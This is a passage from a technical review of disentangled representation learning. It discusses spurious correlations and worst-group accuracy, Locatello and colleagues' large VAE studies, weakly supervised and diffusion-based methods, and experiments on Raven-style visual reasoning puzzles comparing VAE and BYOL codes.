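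Refitting only the final layer on balanced data assumes that the encoder has already learned the factor that determines the label. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that this assumption has no theoretical justification for networks trained on the misleading labels. An encoder trained without labels to preserve every factor could satisfy the assumption, but so could an entangled encoder that preserves the same information.

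Another fix keeps all the training data and gives more weight to the rare groups, which requires group labels for the training set. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) simulated this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, using 100 noisy inputs that depended on the label and 100 much cleaner ones that depended on a misleading attribute. The attribute agreed with the label in 90% of examples. Even with equal total weight on each group, the largest models had a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model, because the large models memorised the rare training examples. When the researchers replaced the misleading inputs with noise, large models did best.

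These models worked on random combinations of the inputs, so the simulation does not test a learner that exploits separate axes. But it shows that knowing the groups may not be enough if the misleading feature stays in the representation. For large models, Sagawa and colleagues found that discarding majority-group examples worked much better than reweighting.

### Outside information about the spurious factor

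The images alone do not show that colour is the misleading factor. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set that contains only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The images and numerical labels are the same whether the task is to classify birds, which makes the background spurious, or to classify backgrounds, which makes the bird spurious. The paper's method gets the missing information from a word for what is being classified, such as "bird".

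A few exceptions to the pattern do not settle the question when both features are imperfect. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with two binary features that match the label 75% and 85% of the time. Two different processes can produce exactly the same data:

- The first feature determines the label with 75% reliability everywhere. The second matches the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other.
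- The second feature determines the label with 85% reliability everywhere. The first matches the label 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other.

Once the two halves are pooled, the features and labels have the same joint distribution under both processes, so no method can tell from the pooled data which feature will remain reliable, even with unlimited labels. Unlabelled images contain even less information because they do not show what the task is.

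Lin and colleagues built both versions from coloured handwritten digits. In the test data, the misleading feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Told which half each image came from? | Test accuracy, shape reliable | Test accuracy, colour reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Inferring the halves from a first model's behaviour (EIIL) | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
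| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

IRM looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across *environments*, data sets collected under different conditions. EIIL did well when its built-in assumption was true and failed when the opposite was true. Lin and colleagues suggest that easily obtained information, such as the time or place of collection, can sometimes replace environment labels.

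Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that, in a linear model, no amount of data can identify the stable features if the misleading link is equally strong in every environment. If the link varies in enough directions, the number of examples needed scales with the inverse square of the variation, so halving the variation quadruples the data required.

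A separated code makes this variation easier to detect. Suppose colour agrees with the label in 95% of images in one toy data set and 75% in another. Coordinate 1 has a correlation of 0.8 with the label in both data sets, while the correlation for coordinate 2, which encodes colour, falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Checking each coordinate separately therefore reveals that colour is unstable. In the rotated code, both correlations change, one from −0.13 to 0.27 and the other from 0.92 to 0.78, so neither coordinate is stable.

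### Independence penalties and correlated factors

The correlation that misleads the classifier can also prevent the encoder from separating the factors. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise total correlation, which is zero only when the coordinates are independent. In the toy training set, an image's colour provides 0.71 of the one bit needed to determine its shape. A code that represented colour and shape perfectly in separate coordinates would therefore have a total correlation of 0.71 bits.

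An entangled code can avoid the penalty without losing information. Let coordinate A be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let coordinate B be +1 for the usual combinations (red squares and blue circles) and −1 for the others. A and B are independent because B is +1 for 95% of the images of each colour. The shape can still be recovered from their product, which is +1 for squares and −1 for circles.

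But a linear predictor cannot compute a product. Whatever weights it uses on A and B, it misclassifies every example in at least one of the four groups, so its worst-group accuracy is 0% even after training on a balanced sample. In this example, the independence penalty favours a code for which the simple repair of training a linear predictor on balanced data does not work.

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, proved that when continuous factors are correlated but the model's prior has independent coordinates, the model can match the data distribution perfectly only with an entangled code. With a separated code, independent draws would produce too many unusual combinations. In the toy set, half of the generated images would be blue squares or red circles, instead of 5%. The entangled code therefore fits correlated data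 better, whereas Locatello and colleagues' theorem allows both codes to fit equally well when the true factors are independent.

The conflict remains even when every factor is labelled. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) proved in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* that if two factors are correlated and each has its own part of the code, forcing those parts to be independent makes at least one lose information about its factor. They calculated the effect for two factors with a correlation of 0.8 and slightly noisy observations. The percentages are the share of the factors' variance that the predictions explain.

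| Training objective | Correlated data | Uncorrelated data |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Prediction error and independence | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Prediction error and conditional independence | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Conditional independence requires the parts of the code to be independent only among examples that share a value of one factor. Among squares, for example, the shape part should reveal nothing about colour. This lowers accuracy by one percentage point on the correlated data and removes the drop when the correlation disappears. But it requires labels for the factors, and Funke and colleagues acknowledge that users must know in advance which correlations to ignore. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) argues that the factors can remain correlated among examples with the same label value, in which case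 the condition should apply within hidden subtypes.

*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) drops the independence requirement without needing labels. It requires only that every combination of coordinate values be possible, however rare. Its penalty measures how far the observed pairs of values are from covering all combinations. The separated toy code meets this requirement because blue squares and red circles do occur. The entangled code made of A and B also meets it, so the requirement removes the bias against separation but does not guarantee separation.

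Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, add the condition that small changes in different factors must alter the pixels in perpendicular directions. They prove that this identifies even correlated factors, provided that all combinations of factor values are possible and some technical smoothness assumptions hold. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, also derive identifiability from how factors act on the data instead of how often their values occur together. These results avoid the conflict where their assumptions hold, but they don't show which recovered factor is spurious.

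### The cost of keeping a correlated feature

Liu and colleagues give another argument for dropping the misleading feature, based on the random error in a model's estimated weights. They assume the outcome is a linear function of the core feature plus noise of variance σ². The misleading feature has correlation ρ with the core feature in the training data and none in the test data. They fit the model to n examples by ordinary least squares.

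If each feature is a single number with the same variance in training and testing, the expected excess squared error on the test data is:

- σ²/n with the core feature alone;
- 2σ²/(n(1 − ρ²)) with both features.

The factor of 2 comes from estimating two weights instead of one. The factor 1/(1 − ρ²) arises because the two features nearly always vary together in training, so the data contain little evidence about how to split the weight between them. Errors in this split mostly cancel out in training, but not once the correlation disappears.

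For factors that agree 95% of the time, ρ is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and 1/(1 − ρ²) is about 5.3. Including the second feature multiplies the excess error by twice that, or about 10.5. With 100 examples and σ² = 1, the error rises from 0.010 with the core feature alone to 0.105 with both features. Reducing it to 0.010 again would take about 1,050 examples.

This could greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but only if the core feature is measured without error. In that case the correct weight on the misleading feature is zero, and as n grows least squares approaches that weight and both excess errors shrink towards zero. In the toy example, coordinate 1 is wrong for 10% of images, so least squares converges to weights of about 0.32 on shape and 0.67 on colour, and more labels do not fix the failure. The bound does not cover this failure, because it describes error that disappears with enough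 labels. It also applies to squared error averaged over the test distribution, not to accuracy in the worst group.

The theorem also assumes that the core feature is known. Liu and colleagues prove that when it is unknown, keeping both features is the safest choice once there are enough examples, because dropping the wrong one leaves an error that more data cannot remove.

### When separation should help

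The case for the hypothesis is strongest when shape predicts the label perfectly but is hard to extract from pixels, while colour is easy to extract but predicts the label imperfectly. An encoder that gave each factor its own accurate coordinate would make shape as easy to use as colour. A learner could then discard any coordinate that disagreed with the label on even one image. If colour agrees with the label 95% of the time, a set of 59 labelled images has a 95% chance of including at least one blue square or red circle, which is enough to rule out colour. If colour agreed 99% of the time, this would take 299 images, and if it always agreed, no number of images would be enough.

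In this case separation protects the minority groups without group labels or a balanced sample, but only under demanding conditions:

- **The encoder separates the factors even if they are correlated in its own training data.** An independence penalty works against this.
- **The core factor is easier to read reliably than the correlation is strong.** In the toy example, with colour agreeing 95% of the time, the best predictor has a worst-group accuracy of 0% if coordinate 1 is right for 94% of images, and 96% if it is right for 96%. That improvement comes from informativeness, and an entangled code with equally accurate information would allow it too.
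- **The label depends on few coordinates in a simple way, and the learner takes advantage of this.** A rotation-invariant learner gains nothing from the separated axes.

When the core factor, as read from the representation, predicts the label less reliably than a misleading correlation does, protecting the worst group requires outside information from a balanced sample, differing environments, or a person who knows what the label means. A separated representation can still reduce how much of that information is needed.

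## Experiments on reading factors from few labels

In theory, a learner needs fewer labels with a disentangled code when the task depends on few factors and the learner can use the code's axes. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues tested whether encoders trained without labels reduce the number of labels needed for the simplest task available, predicting the factors from the code.

### The 12,000-model study

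The experiments compared six kinds of VAE. Three were β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE. Two were versions of DIP-VAE. One pushes the covariances between the encoder's means towards zero, and the other does the same for codes sampled around those means. The sixth, AnnealedVAE, slowly raises a target for the KL penalty during training. The encoder is supposed to first learn the factor that most improves reconstruction, then add the others one at a time.

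Each of the six methods ran on seven image sets, at six penalty strengths and with 50 random seeds, which makes 12,600 models. The seed fixes the random parts of training, such as the initial weights. Repeating the experiments would take about two and a half years on one graphics processor. All the models had the same network architecture and a code of ten coordinates, so models trained on the same image set differed only in method, penalty strength and seed.

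Four of the image sets were dSprites, Shapes3D, Cars3D and SmallNORB, which consists of photographs of small toys. The other three were harder versions of dSprites. One had randomly coloured shapes, one had noise in the background, and one had patches of Edvard Munch's *The Scream* behind the shapes.

For each factor, Locatello and colleagues trained a separate predictor to read its value from the frozen code, using 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 labelled images. They used logistic regression and boosted trees, tested the predictors on further images, and averaged the accuracy over the factors. On a perfectly disentangled code, each predictor would need only one coordinate, which is the sparsest task possible. But the theoretical saving in labels grows with the number of coordinates, so with only ten it can only be small.

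Their measure of label savings was the ratio introduced earlier, accuracy with 100 labels divided by accuracy with 10,000, which they called *statistical efficiency*.

Locatello and colleagues found no reliable relationship between models' disentanglement scores and their efficiency, meaning how little accuracy they lose when labels are scarce. If disentangled codes let predictors learn from fewer labels, models with higher scores should be more efficient.

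Predictor accuracy itself did increase with disentanglement on the versions of dSprites and, to some degree, on Shapes3D, for every disentanglement score except one. On the other image sets the relationship was weaker or absent. Even where it held, accuracy may have been higher simply because the more disentangled codes were more informative.

### An exception in the longer version

The 2020 journal version of the study added a seventh disentanglement score and photographs of a robot arm from MPI3D, which brought the total to more than 14,000 models. Locatello and colleagues kept their main conclusion but reported an exception. On Shapes3D, and to some extent on Cars3D, models with higher DCI disentanglement or a higher MIG also had higher statistical efficiency when the predictor was boosted trees. When they sorted the Shapes3D models into three groups by score, trees trained on 100 labels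 were more accurate for the more disentangled groups.

Logistic regression showed no such pattern. The theory predicts this difference, because the experiments used a software library whose logistic regression has an L2 penalty by default, so only the trees could benefit from aligned axes. Still, the pattern appeared clearly on only one of eight image sets.

### How the efficiency score misleads

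A code can gain efficiency simply by losing accuracy with 10,000 labels, as these invented figures show:

| Code | 100 labels | 10,000 labels | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: starting point | 60% | 80% | 0.75 |
| B: has lost fine detail | 60% | 65% | 0.92 |
| C: better than A throughout | 72% | 96% | 0.75 |
| D: empty, so the predictor guesses among four values | 25% | 25% | 1.00 |

Code B has a higher efficiency score than code A, even though it is no better with 100 labels and much worse with 10,000. Code D has a perfect efficiency score despite being useless.

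Locatello and colleagues ran into this problem in their own data. Some AnnealedVAE models had high efficiency on the version of dSprites with *The Scream* in the background. Their accuracy was already low with 10,000 labels, so it could not fall much further with only 100.

The score can also hide an improvement. Code C gets 12 percentage points more than A from the same 100 labels, yet their efficiency is identical. The null result on efficiency therefore doesn't rule out that disentangled codes give better accuracy from few labels, as they did on some of the image sets. A fairer comparison would take codes that reach the same accuracy with 10,000 labels and compare their accuracy with 100. This would also remove much of the difference in informativeness.

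### Few of the models were well disentangled

Locatello and colleagues warned against overinterpreting their negative result, because their models did not reliably produce disentangled codes. They wrote that encoders trained with some labels might give a different result.

The training method alone explained 37% of the variance in models' disentanglement scores on average. The method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. In many cases, a model with a poor penalty strength scored higher than one with a good penalty strength because it had a luckier seed.

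The journal version repeats these two percentages, but they match only the original seven image sets and six scores. Averaging over all the results in its appendix, including the new image set and the new score, gives 43% and 64%. The seed's share also varies widely. For the FactorVAE score on Cars3D, method and strength together explained 41% of the variation, and the seed explained the other 59%.

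The penalties worked poorly partly because most of them act on codes drawn at random around the encoder's means, whereas the predictors receive the means themselves. As the penalty grew stronger, the total correlation of the random draws generally fell, but for several methods the total correlation of the means rose. The exception was the version of DIP-VAE that penalises the means directly.

For example, suppose two coordinates always have the same mean, which varies between images with a variance of 0.01, and each draw adds independent noise with a variance of 0.99 to each coordinate. The draws have a correlation of 0.01, so a penalty on them is close to zero, even though the means have a correlation of 1. Since the factors in these image sets are independent, correlated means show that two coordinates share information about at least one factor.

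### Choosing a good model without labels

Large differences between runs would matter less if we could tell which runs had succeeded. Locatello and colleagues tried three ways to do this without factor labels for the image set in question.

They first looked for a method or penalty strength that usually works, but no method was consistently best, and no single way of setting the strength worked across image sets. They then checked quantities that don't require labels, including the reconstruction error, the KL penalty and the total correlation. Some of these correlated with disentanglement on some image sets, but not consistently.

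The last approach was to tune a model on an image set with known factors and reuse its settings elsewhere. The method and strength that scored best for one seed were selected, and a model trained with these settings and another seed was compared with a randomly chosen model. The table gives the share of 10,000 trials in which the tuned settings did at least as well. Ignoring ties, randomly chosen settings would do at least as well about half the time.

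| Where the settings were reused | Same disentanglement score | Randomly chosen score |
|---|---|---|
| Same image set | 80.7% | 62.6% |
| Randomly chosen image set | 59.3% | 54.9% |

The settings worked well only on the image set that had supplied the labels. The figures in the 2020 version are all within 2.2 percentage points of these. Even with good settings, the result depends on the random seed, so a user would still not know whether a particular run had worked.

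Choosing models by their disentanglement scores would take many labels. The study computed these scores from 10,000 or more examples with known factors, at least a hundred times as many as the few-label test used. In the journal version, Locatello and colleagues recomputed the scores from 100 examples and found them much less stable.

The choice of score can also change which model ranks higher. The journal version describes two Shapes3D models that look about equally disentangled when one varies each coordinate and decodes the result. The first has the higher MIG (0.66 against 0.33), but the second has the higher DCI disentanglement (0.94 against 0.77). MIG falls when several coordinates encode the same factor, but it does not penalise a coordinate for encoding several factors. DCI disentanglement penalises the second case but not the first.

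### Image pairs as weak supervision

If the problem with the 2019 study was that its encoders rarely separated the factors, a method that separates them reliably should give a better test. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, trained encoders on pairs of images that share some factors and differ in others. For example, in two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm, some joints will have moved and others will not. Nobody has to record which factors changed or how many.

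They proved that, under certain assumptions, the impossibility result for single images does not extend to such pairs. They assumed that the factors are independent and continuous, that the process generating the images is smooth and reversible, and that exactly k factors change in each pair. The set of unchanged factors must also vary enough that, for every factor, there can be two pairs in which it is the only factor unchanged in both. With unlimited data and a known k, any model that meets these assumptions and reproduces the distribution of pairs recovers each factor in its own coordinate, up to reordering and possibly nonlinear rescaling.

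Their practical method, Ada-GVAE, adapts the β-VAE and estimates which factors changed:

1. Encode both images, which gives a bell curve for each coordinate of each image.
2. For each coordinate i, compute the KL divergence δᵢ between the two bell curves.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest of these: τ = ½ (max δᵢ + min δᵢ).
4. Treat coordinates with δᵢ below τ as unchanged, and replace their two bell curves with a single one that has the average mean and variance.
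5. Decode both images from the resulting codes, and train the network on the usual β-VAE objective.

A red square and a blue square from the toy set differ only in colour. If every coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1, the separated code gives a divergence of 0 for shape and 2²/(2 × 0.1²) = 200 for colour. The threshold is 100, so the method averages shape, which changes nothing, but not colour. On the rotated code, both coordinates have a divergence of 100, so a tiny difference between them decides which one the method treats as unchanged. Averaging that coordinate merges two values that should differ. When factors take many values, this loses information that the decoder needs, so training favours codes in which unchanged factors have their own coordinates.

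Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on image pairs from five datasets and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised models. They also trained more than a million predictors on the codes. They selected the pair-trained models with the lowest reconstruction loss, a criterion that requires no factor labels.

The adaptive methods consistently produced more disentangled codes than the unsupervised ones. They were competitive even with the best unsupervised models, which the researchers picked using factor labels. They also worked better when fewer factors changed between the two images in a pair. The adaptive methods largely solve the model selection problem for anyone who has suitable pairs. But the pairs in these experiments were ideal, because the researchers made them by resampling known factors of synthetic images or of carefully controlled photographs.

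The evidence that the codes save labels is weaker. Locatello and colleagues repeated the 2019 prediction task with the same predictors and numbers of labels. In general, predictions were more accurate with codes from Ada-GVAE models that had a lower reconstruction loss. The researchers concluded that the best of these codes are useful for training accurate classifiers.

This is a rank correlation, so it shows the direction of the relationship but not the size of any gain. It could also reflect how much information a code keeps about the image, since codes that allow better reconstruction usually keep more. The same codes did improve learning from few examples on visual reasoning puzzles, which depend on relations between factors.

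### Diffusion and flow-based methods

Newer methods separate the factors of synthetic images much better than the VAEs of 2019, even without pairs. On Shapes3D, the average DCI disentanglement is 0.61 for β-TCVAE and 0.98 for the method in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (February 2026). On the simple renderings of MPI3D-toy, the scores are 0.24 and 0.71. The 2026 method's results also vary less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.03 on Shapes3D, compared with 0.11 for β-TCVAE.

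Most of these newer methods use a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. An encoder summarises the original image as a set of short vectors, each intended for one factor, and the diffusion model uses these vectors to help remove the noise. The two train together, so the encoder learns to supply the information that the noise hides.

*Disentangling Disentangled Representations* (2024, published at a computer vision conference in 2025) adds two techniques to this design. Dynamic Gaussian anchoring (DyGA) sorts the values of each vector into clusters and moves each value slightly towards the centre of its cluster, which sharpens the boundaries between, say, red and blue. The other technique randomly blocks some connections inside the diffusion network so that the network relies more on the encoder.

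The 2026 method replaces step-by-step denoising with flow matching. It draws a straight line from a random noise vector x₀ to a compressed version of the image x₁:

xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

As t goes from 0 to 1, the point xₜ moves along the line at the constant velocity x₁ − x₀. The network learns to predict this velocity from xₜ, t and the factor vectors. The method then divides the predicted velocity among the factor vectors and penalises overlap between their shares, which discourages two vectors from accounting for the same part of the image.

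Both papers train boosted trees on the codes with 100 and 1,000 labels and report accuracy as a percentage of what the same trees reach with 10,000. This is the efficiency score from the 2019 study. The table shows the 100-label results and disentanglement scores reported in the flow-matching paper. DisDiff, FDAE and EncDiff are earlier diffusion methods.

| Method | Shapes3D: DCI | Shapes3D: accuracy retained | MPI3D-toy: DCI | MPI3D-toy: accuracy retained |
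|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisDiff | 0.723 | 73.2% | 0.337 | 70.0% |
| FDAE | 0.917 | 74.6% | 0.528 | 74.5% |
| EncDiff | 0.969 | 77.2% | 0.685 | 70.1% |
| DyGA | 0.938 | 86.3% | 0.627 | 75.7% |
| Flow matching | 0.977 | 89.0% | 0.710 | 75.9% |

With 100 labels on Shapes3D, the flow-matching code retains 2.7 percentage points more of its reference accuracy than DyGA does. On MPI3D-toy the lead is 0.2 points, well below the standard deviation between runs of 1.2 points. With 1,000 labels, the flow-matching code leads by 0.4 points on Shapes3D and 1.1 points on MPI3D-toy.

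Across the five methods, those with more disentangled representations tend to retain more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.9 on Shapes3D and 0.7 on MPI3D-toy. This is more encouraging than the 2019 result, but five methods is a small sample, and they differ in much more than disentanglement. EncDiff is an exception, with a higher DCI score than DyGA on both image sets but 9.1 points less retained accuracy on Shapes3D and 5.6 points less on MPI3D-toy. Something other than the property DCI measures must explain that gap.

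Neither paper gives the absolute accuracies behind its percentages, so the weakness of the ratio applies here too. The flow-matching code's informativeness on Shapes3D is 0.999 in a separate test, so its accuracy is probably close to 100% with 10,000 labels and close to 89% with 100. The paper gives no such figure for the competing methods. However, a method with a lower ratio could match the flow-matching code with 100 labels only if it were more accurate with 10,000, which is hardly possible on Shapes3D if the flow-matching code is already near the maximum. On MPI3D-toy the ratios are much closer, so small differences in accuracy with 10,000 labels could change how the methods rank with 100.

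The comparison also lacks an entangled baseline. All five methods are designed for disentanglement, and the few-label results do not include the VAEs from the earlier studies. *Disentangling Disentangled Representations* states that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had tried this prediction task on these image sets before, although the 2019 study had run it on Shapes3D with the same kind of trees.

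One variant of the model in the flow-matching paper could have served as a baseline. Its factor vectors influence the network by a different route, and its code is much less disentangled, with DCI scores of 0.684 on Shapes3D and 0.440 on MPI3D-toy. The paper does not report how this variant performs with 100 labels. If it were as accurate as the full model when both had 10,000 labels but less accurate when both had 100, that would be much better evidence that disentanglement itself reduces the number of labels needed.

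Other recent work cites label savings as a motive but does not focus on testing them. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) opens by claiming that breaking data into reusable parts dramatically improves data efficiency. Its main experiments measure disentanglement, how well the learned representation predicts object properties, and how cleanly one can swap parts between images.

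## Experiments on visual reasoning puzzles

The few-label tests involved predicting one factor at a time, and higher disentanglement did not reliably reduce the number of labels needed. A task that combines several factors might depend more on how the code arranges them. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) tested this with puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test from the 1930s. They concluded that disentangled codes let a network learn the puzzles from fewer examples. A larger 2024 study explained the same pattern differently.

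### The puzzles

Each puzzle is a 3×3 grid of images with the bottom-right image missing, plus six candidates to fill the gap. One, two or three factors stay constant within each row. The same factors are constant in all three rows, but their values can differ from row to row.

In one Shapes3D puzzle, each row keeps the same wall colour, object shape and viewing angle. The two visible images in the last row show a cylinder in front of a blue wall from the same angle, so the right answer must too. The solver needs the two complete rows to work out which factors matter, because the two images in the last row might also have the same floor colour by chance.

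A program generates the puzzles in four steps:

1. Choose at random how many factors to hold constant, and which ones.
2. Choose a value of each constant factor for each row.
3. Fill in the other factors at random, drawing again if one of them happens to be constant across the first two rows.
4. Make five wrong candidates by starting from the right answer and redrawing one constant factor, along with all the free ones, until the image breaks the rule.

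A wrong candidate can therefore match the right answer on some of the constant factors, so a solver that detects only one of them may choose a wrong candidate.

The images came from Shapes3D and a modified dSprites. Van Steenkiste and colleagues removed rotation from the dSprites puzzles, since a square looks the same after a quarter turn, and added object colour and background shade. They also used fewer values for some factors so that people could tell the values apart by eye.

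### How the relation network picks an answer

The solver is a Wild Relation Network, which Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, designed for similar puzzles. It scores one candidate at a time:

1. The encoder turns the eight visible images and the candidate into nine codes.
2. A small network g takes two codes at a time and outputs a list of numbers about how the two images relate. It does this for all 36 pairs.
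3. The relation network adds up the 36 outputs.
4. A second small network f turns the total into a score.

For a candidate a, this gives

score(a) = f( Σ g(eᵢ, eⱼ) )

where the sum runs over all pairs of the nine codes. The relation network scores all six candidates and picks the highest. Because the encoder is frozen, only f and g learn from the puzzles.

To solve a puzzle, g has to detect when two images share a factor. In the separated toy code, a red square is (1, 1) and a red circle is (−1, 1), so the colour coordinates match. In the rotated code they are (0, 1.41) and (−1.41, 0), so both coordinates differ even though the colour is the same. The second coordinate minus the first is still 1.41 for both images, but g has to learn to compute that difference.

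This may not be much of a handicap. With plain gradient descent and rotationally symmetric initial weights, g would be a rotation-invariant learner of the kind Ng described. In these experiments g was trained with Adam, which sets a separate step size for each weight, so the invariance is not exact. Still, the theory gives little reason to expect a large benefit from the axes alone.

### Faster learning from disentangled codes

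Van Steenkiste and colleagues trained 360 encoders, one for each combination of the six VAE methods from the 12,000-model study, six penalty strengths, five seeds and the two image sets. Each encoder produced a code with ten coordinates. The researchers then trained ten relation networks on each encoder's code, 3,600 in all.

After 100,000 training steps, relation networks that used the codes had an average accuracy of about 80% on dSprites and 90% on Shapes3D, compared with 17% for guessing. Relation networks that had to learn their own encoder from the puzzles did poorly on average, because some runs never did better than guessing. Networks given the true factors did well after only a few steps.

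To test whether disentanglement mattered, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between each of a code's scores and the average accuracy of its relation networks. A rank correlation is 1 if the two orderings are identical, 0 if unrelated and −1 if reversed. The BetaVAE score in the table is the older measure by Higgins and colleagues, which the FactorVAE score was meant to replace.

| Score of the code | Image set | 1,000 steps | 5,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
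|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | dSprites | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| FactorVAE | Shapes3D | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.37 | −0.13 |
| BetaVAE | dSprites | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| BetaVAE | Shapes3D | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| MIG | dSprites | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.24 | −0.08 |
| MIG | Shapes3D | 0.37 | 0.12 | −0.08 | −0.43 |
| Reconstruction error | dSprites | −0.26 | −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.67 |
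| Reconstruction error | Shapes3D | −0.01 | −0.30 | −0.38 | −0.52 |

The FactorVAE and BetaVAE scores predicted accuracy fairly well up to about 20,000 steps. After that they predicted it less well, and reconstruction error became the better predictor, with lower error corresponding to higher accuracy. Van Steenkiste and colleagues reasoned that a flexible network can handle any arrangement of the factors once it has seen enough puzzles, so the arrangement matters more early in training, while accuracy eventually depends on whether the code contains the information at all.

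The benefit was modest. When the researchers split the dSprites encoders into a more disentangled half and a less disentangled half, the average accuracy of the two halves differed by at most about seven percentage points at any stage.

Their data also gave some support to the rival explanation, informativeness. On dSprites, puzzle accuracy at 5,000 steps correlated more strongly with how accurately boosted trees could read the factors from the code (0.71) than with the FactorVAE score (0.63). On Shapes3D, however, the correlation was only 0.29 for boosted trees and 0.21 for logistic regression, so that dataset provided better evidence that disentanglement mattered more than informativeness.

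Locatello and colleagues repeated the Shapes3D experiment with encoders trained on image pairs. Codes with lower reconstruction loss led to better puzzle accuracy, again only when the relation networks were trained on few puzzles. As in their factor-reading test, these codes may simply have been more informative.

### How many puzzles count as few

Each training step used 32 newly generated puzzles. There are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible puzzles, so they almost never repeat, and the number of steps also measures how many labelled examples a relation network needs. Training for 1,000 steps takes 32,000 puzzles, 20,000 steps takes 640,000, and 100,000 steps takes 3.2 million.

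This design rules out memorisation, but any benefit from a code could arise because the solver needs fewer examples or because the optimiser needs fewer updates to find a good solution. Someone with 500 labelled puzzles would train on them many times over, and the experiment does not show which codes would do best in that case. Its smallest sample, 32,000 puzzles, is also far larger than the 100 labels used in the factor-reading tests.

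### A competitor with entangled codes

In *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024) repeated the puzzle experiments with 360 VAEs of the same kinds. They added 360 encoders trained with Bootstrap Your Own Latent (BYOL), a method not designed to separate factors.

Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, introduced BYOL as a way to learn from unlabelled photographs. It has no decoder. Two networks, called online and target, process altered versions of the same image:

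1. Random cropping, flipping, colour changes and blurring produce two versions of an image.
2. The online network processes one version and tries to predict the target network's output for the other.
3. Training adjusts the online network to reduce the error 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the prediction and the target's output.
4. The target network's weights move a small step towards the online network's weights.

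After training, only the online encoder is kept. A code that was the same for every image would make the error zero, but Grill and colleagues did not see training produce such a code. They suspect that the extra prediction step and the slow-moving target prevent it.

Nai and colleagues trained five relation networks and five Transformers on each code, for a total of 7,200 solvers. The Transformers, the type of network used in large language models, read the nine codes as a sequence. They trained each solver for 10,000 steps, a tenth as many as in the 2019 study.

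The table shows the best encoder of each type, judged by the average accuracy of its five solvers. MED is a variant of DCI disentanglement that uses mutual information instead of a trained predictor, which makes it easier to compare codes of different lengths.

| Image set and solver | Best VAE: accuracy | Best VAE: MED | Best BYOL: accuracy | Best BYOL: MED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, relation network | 84.8% | 0.60 | 87.1% | 0.13 |
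| Shapes3D, Transformer | 87.0% | 0.68 | 88.0% | 0.12 |
| dSprites, relation network | 68.7% | 0.29 | 72.2% | 0.13 |
| dSprites, Transformer | 66.4% | 0.29 | 78.1% | 0.13 |

BYOL did at least as well in every comparison. On Shapes3D the gaps are smaller than the variation between solvers trained on the same code, so they are best read as ties. The 11.7-point lead on dSprites with a Transformer is harder to dismiss. BYOL was also ahead early in training on Shapes3D with both solvers, so it did not learn more slowly. Nai and colleagues also tried 72 encoders trained with SimSiam, a related method, and the best reached 85.1% on Shapes3D with the relation network.

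How entangled the BYOL codes are depends on the score. MIG, like MED, rates them as more entangled than the VAE codes, with an average on Shapes3D of 0.08 compared with 0.26. But on the FactorVAE score, which best predicted early accuracy in 2019, they averaged 96%, compared with 82% for the VAEs. The BYOL codes had between 32 and 256 coordinates, and a long code can get a perfect FactorVAE score if it has one clean coordinate for each factor, however mixed the rest are. Good performance from BYOL therefore shows that a solver doesn't need every coordinate to represent only one factor, though clean coordinates may still help.

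The BYOL codes were also more informative. Logistic regression predicted the Shapes3D factors from them with an average accuracy of 96.6%, compared with 78.0% for the VAE codes. A code as informative as BYOL's and as well separated as a VAE's might have done better than either.

### Readable factors as the better predictor

Across the VAE codes for Shapes3D, Nai and colleagues found that logistic-regression accuracy, their main measure of informativeness, predicted puzzle accuracy better than any disentanglement score did. The two studies used the same puzzles and the same kinds of encoder, yet they disagree sharply on this measure:

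| Correlation with relation network accuracy, Shapes3D | 1,000 steps | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE score, 2019 study | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| FactorVAE score, 2024 study | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression, 2019 study | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Logistic regression, 2024 study | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

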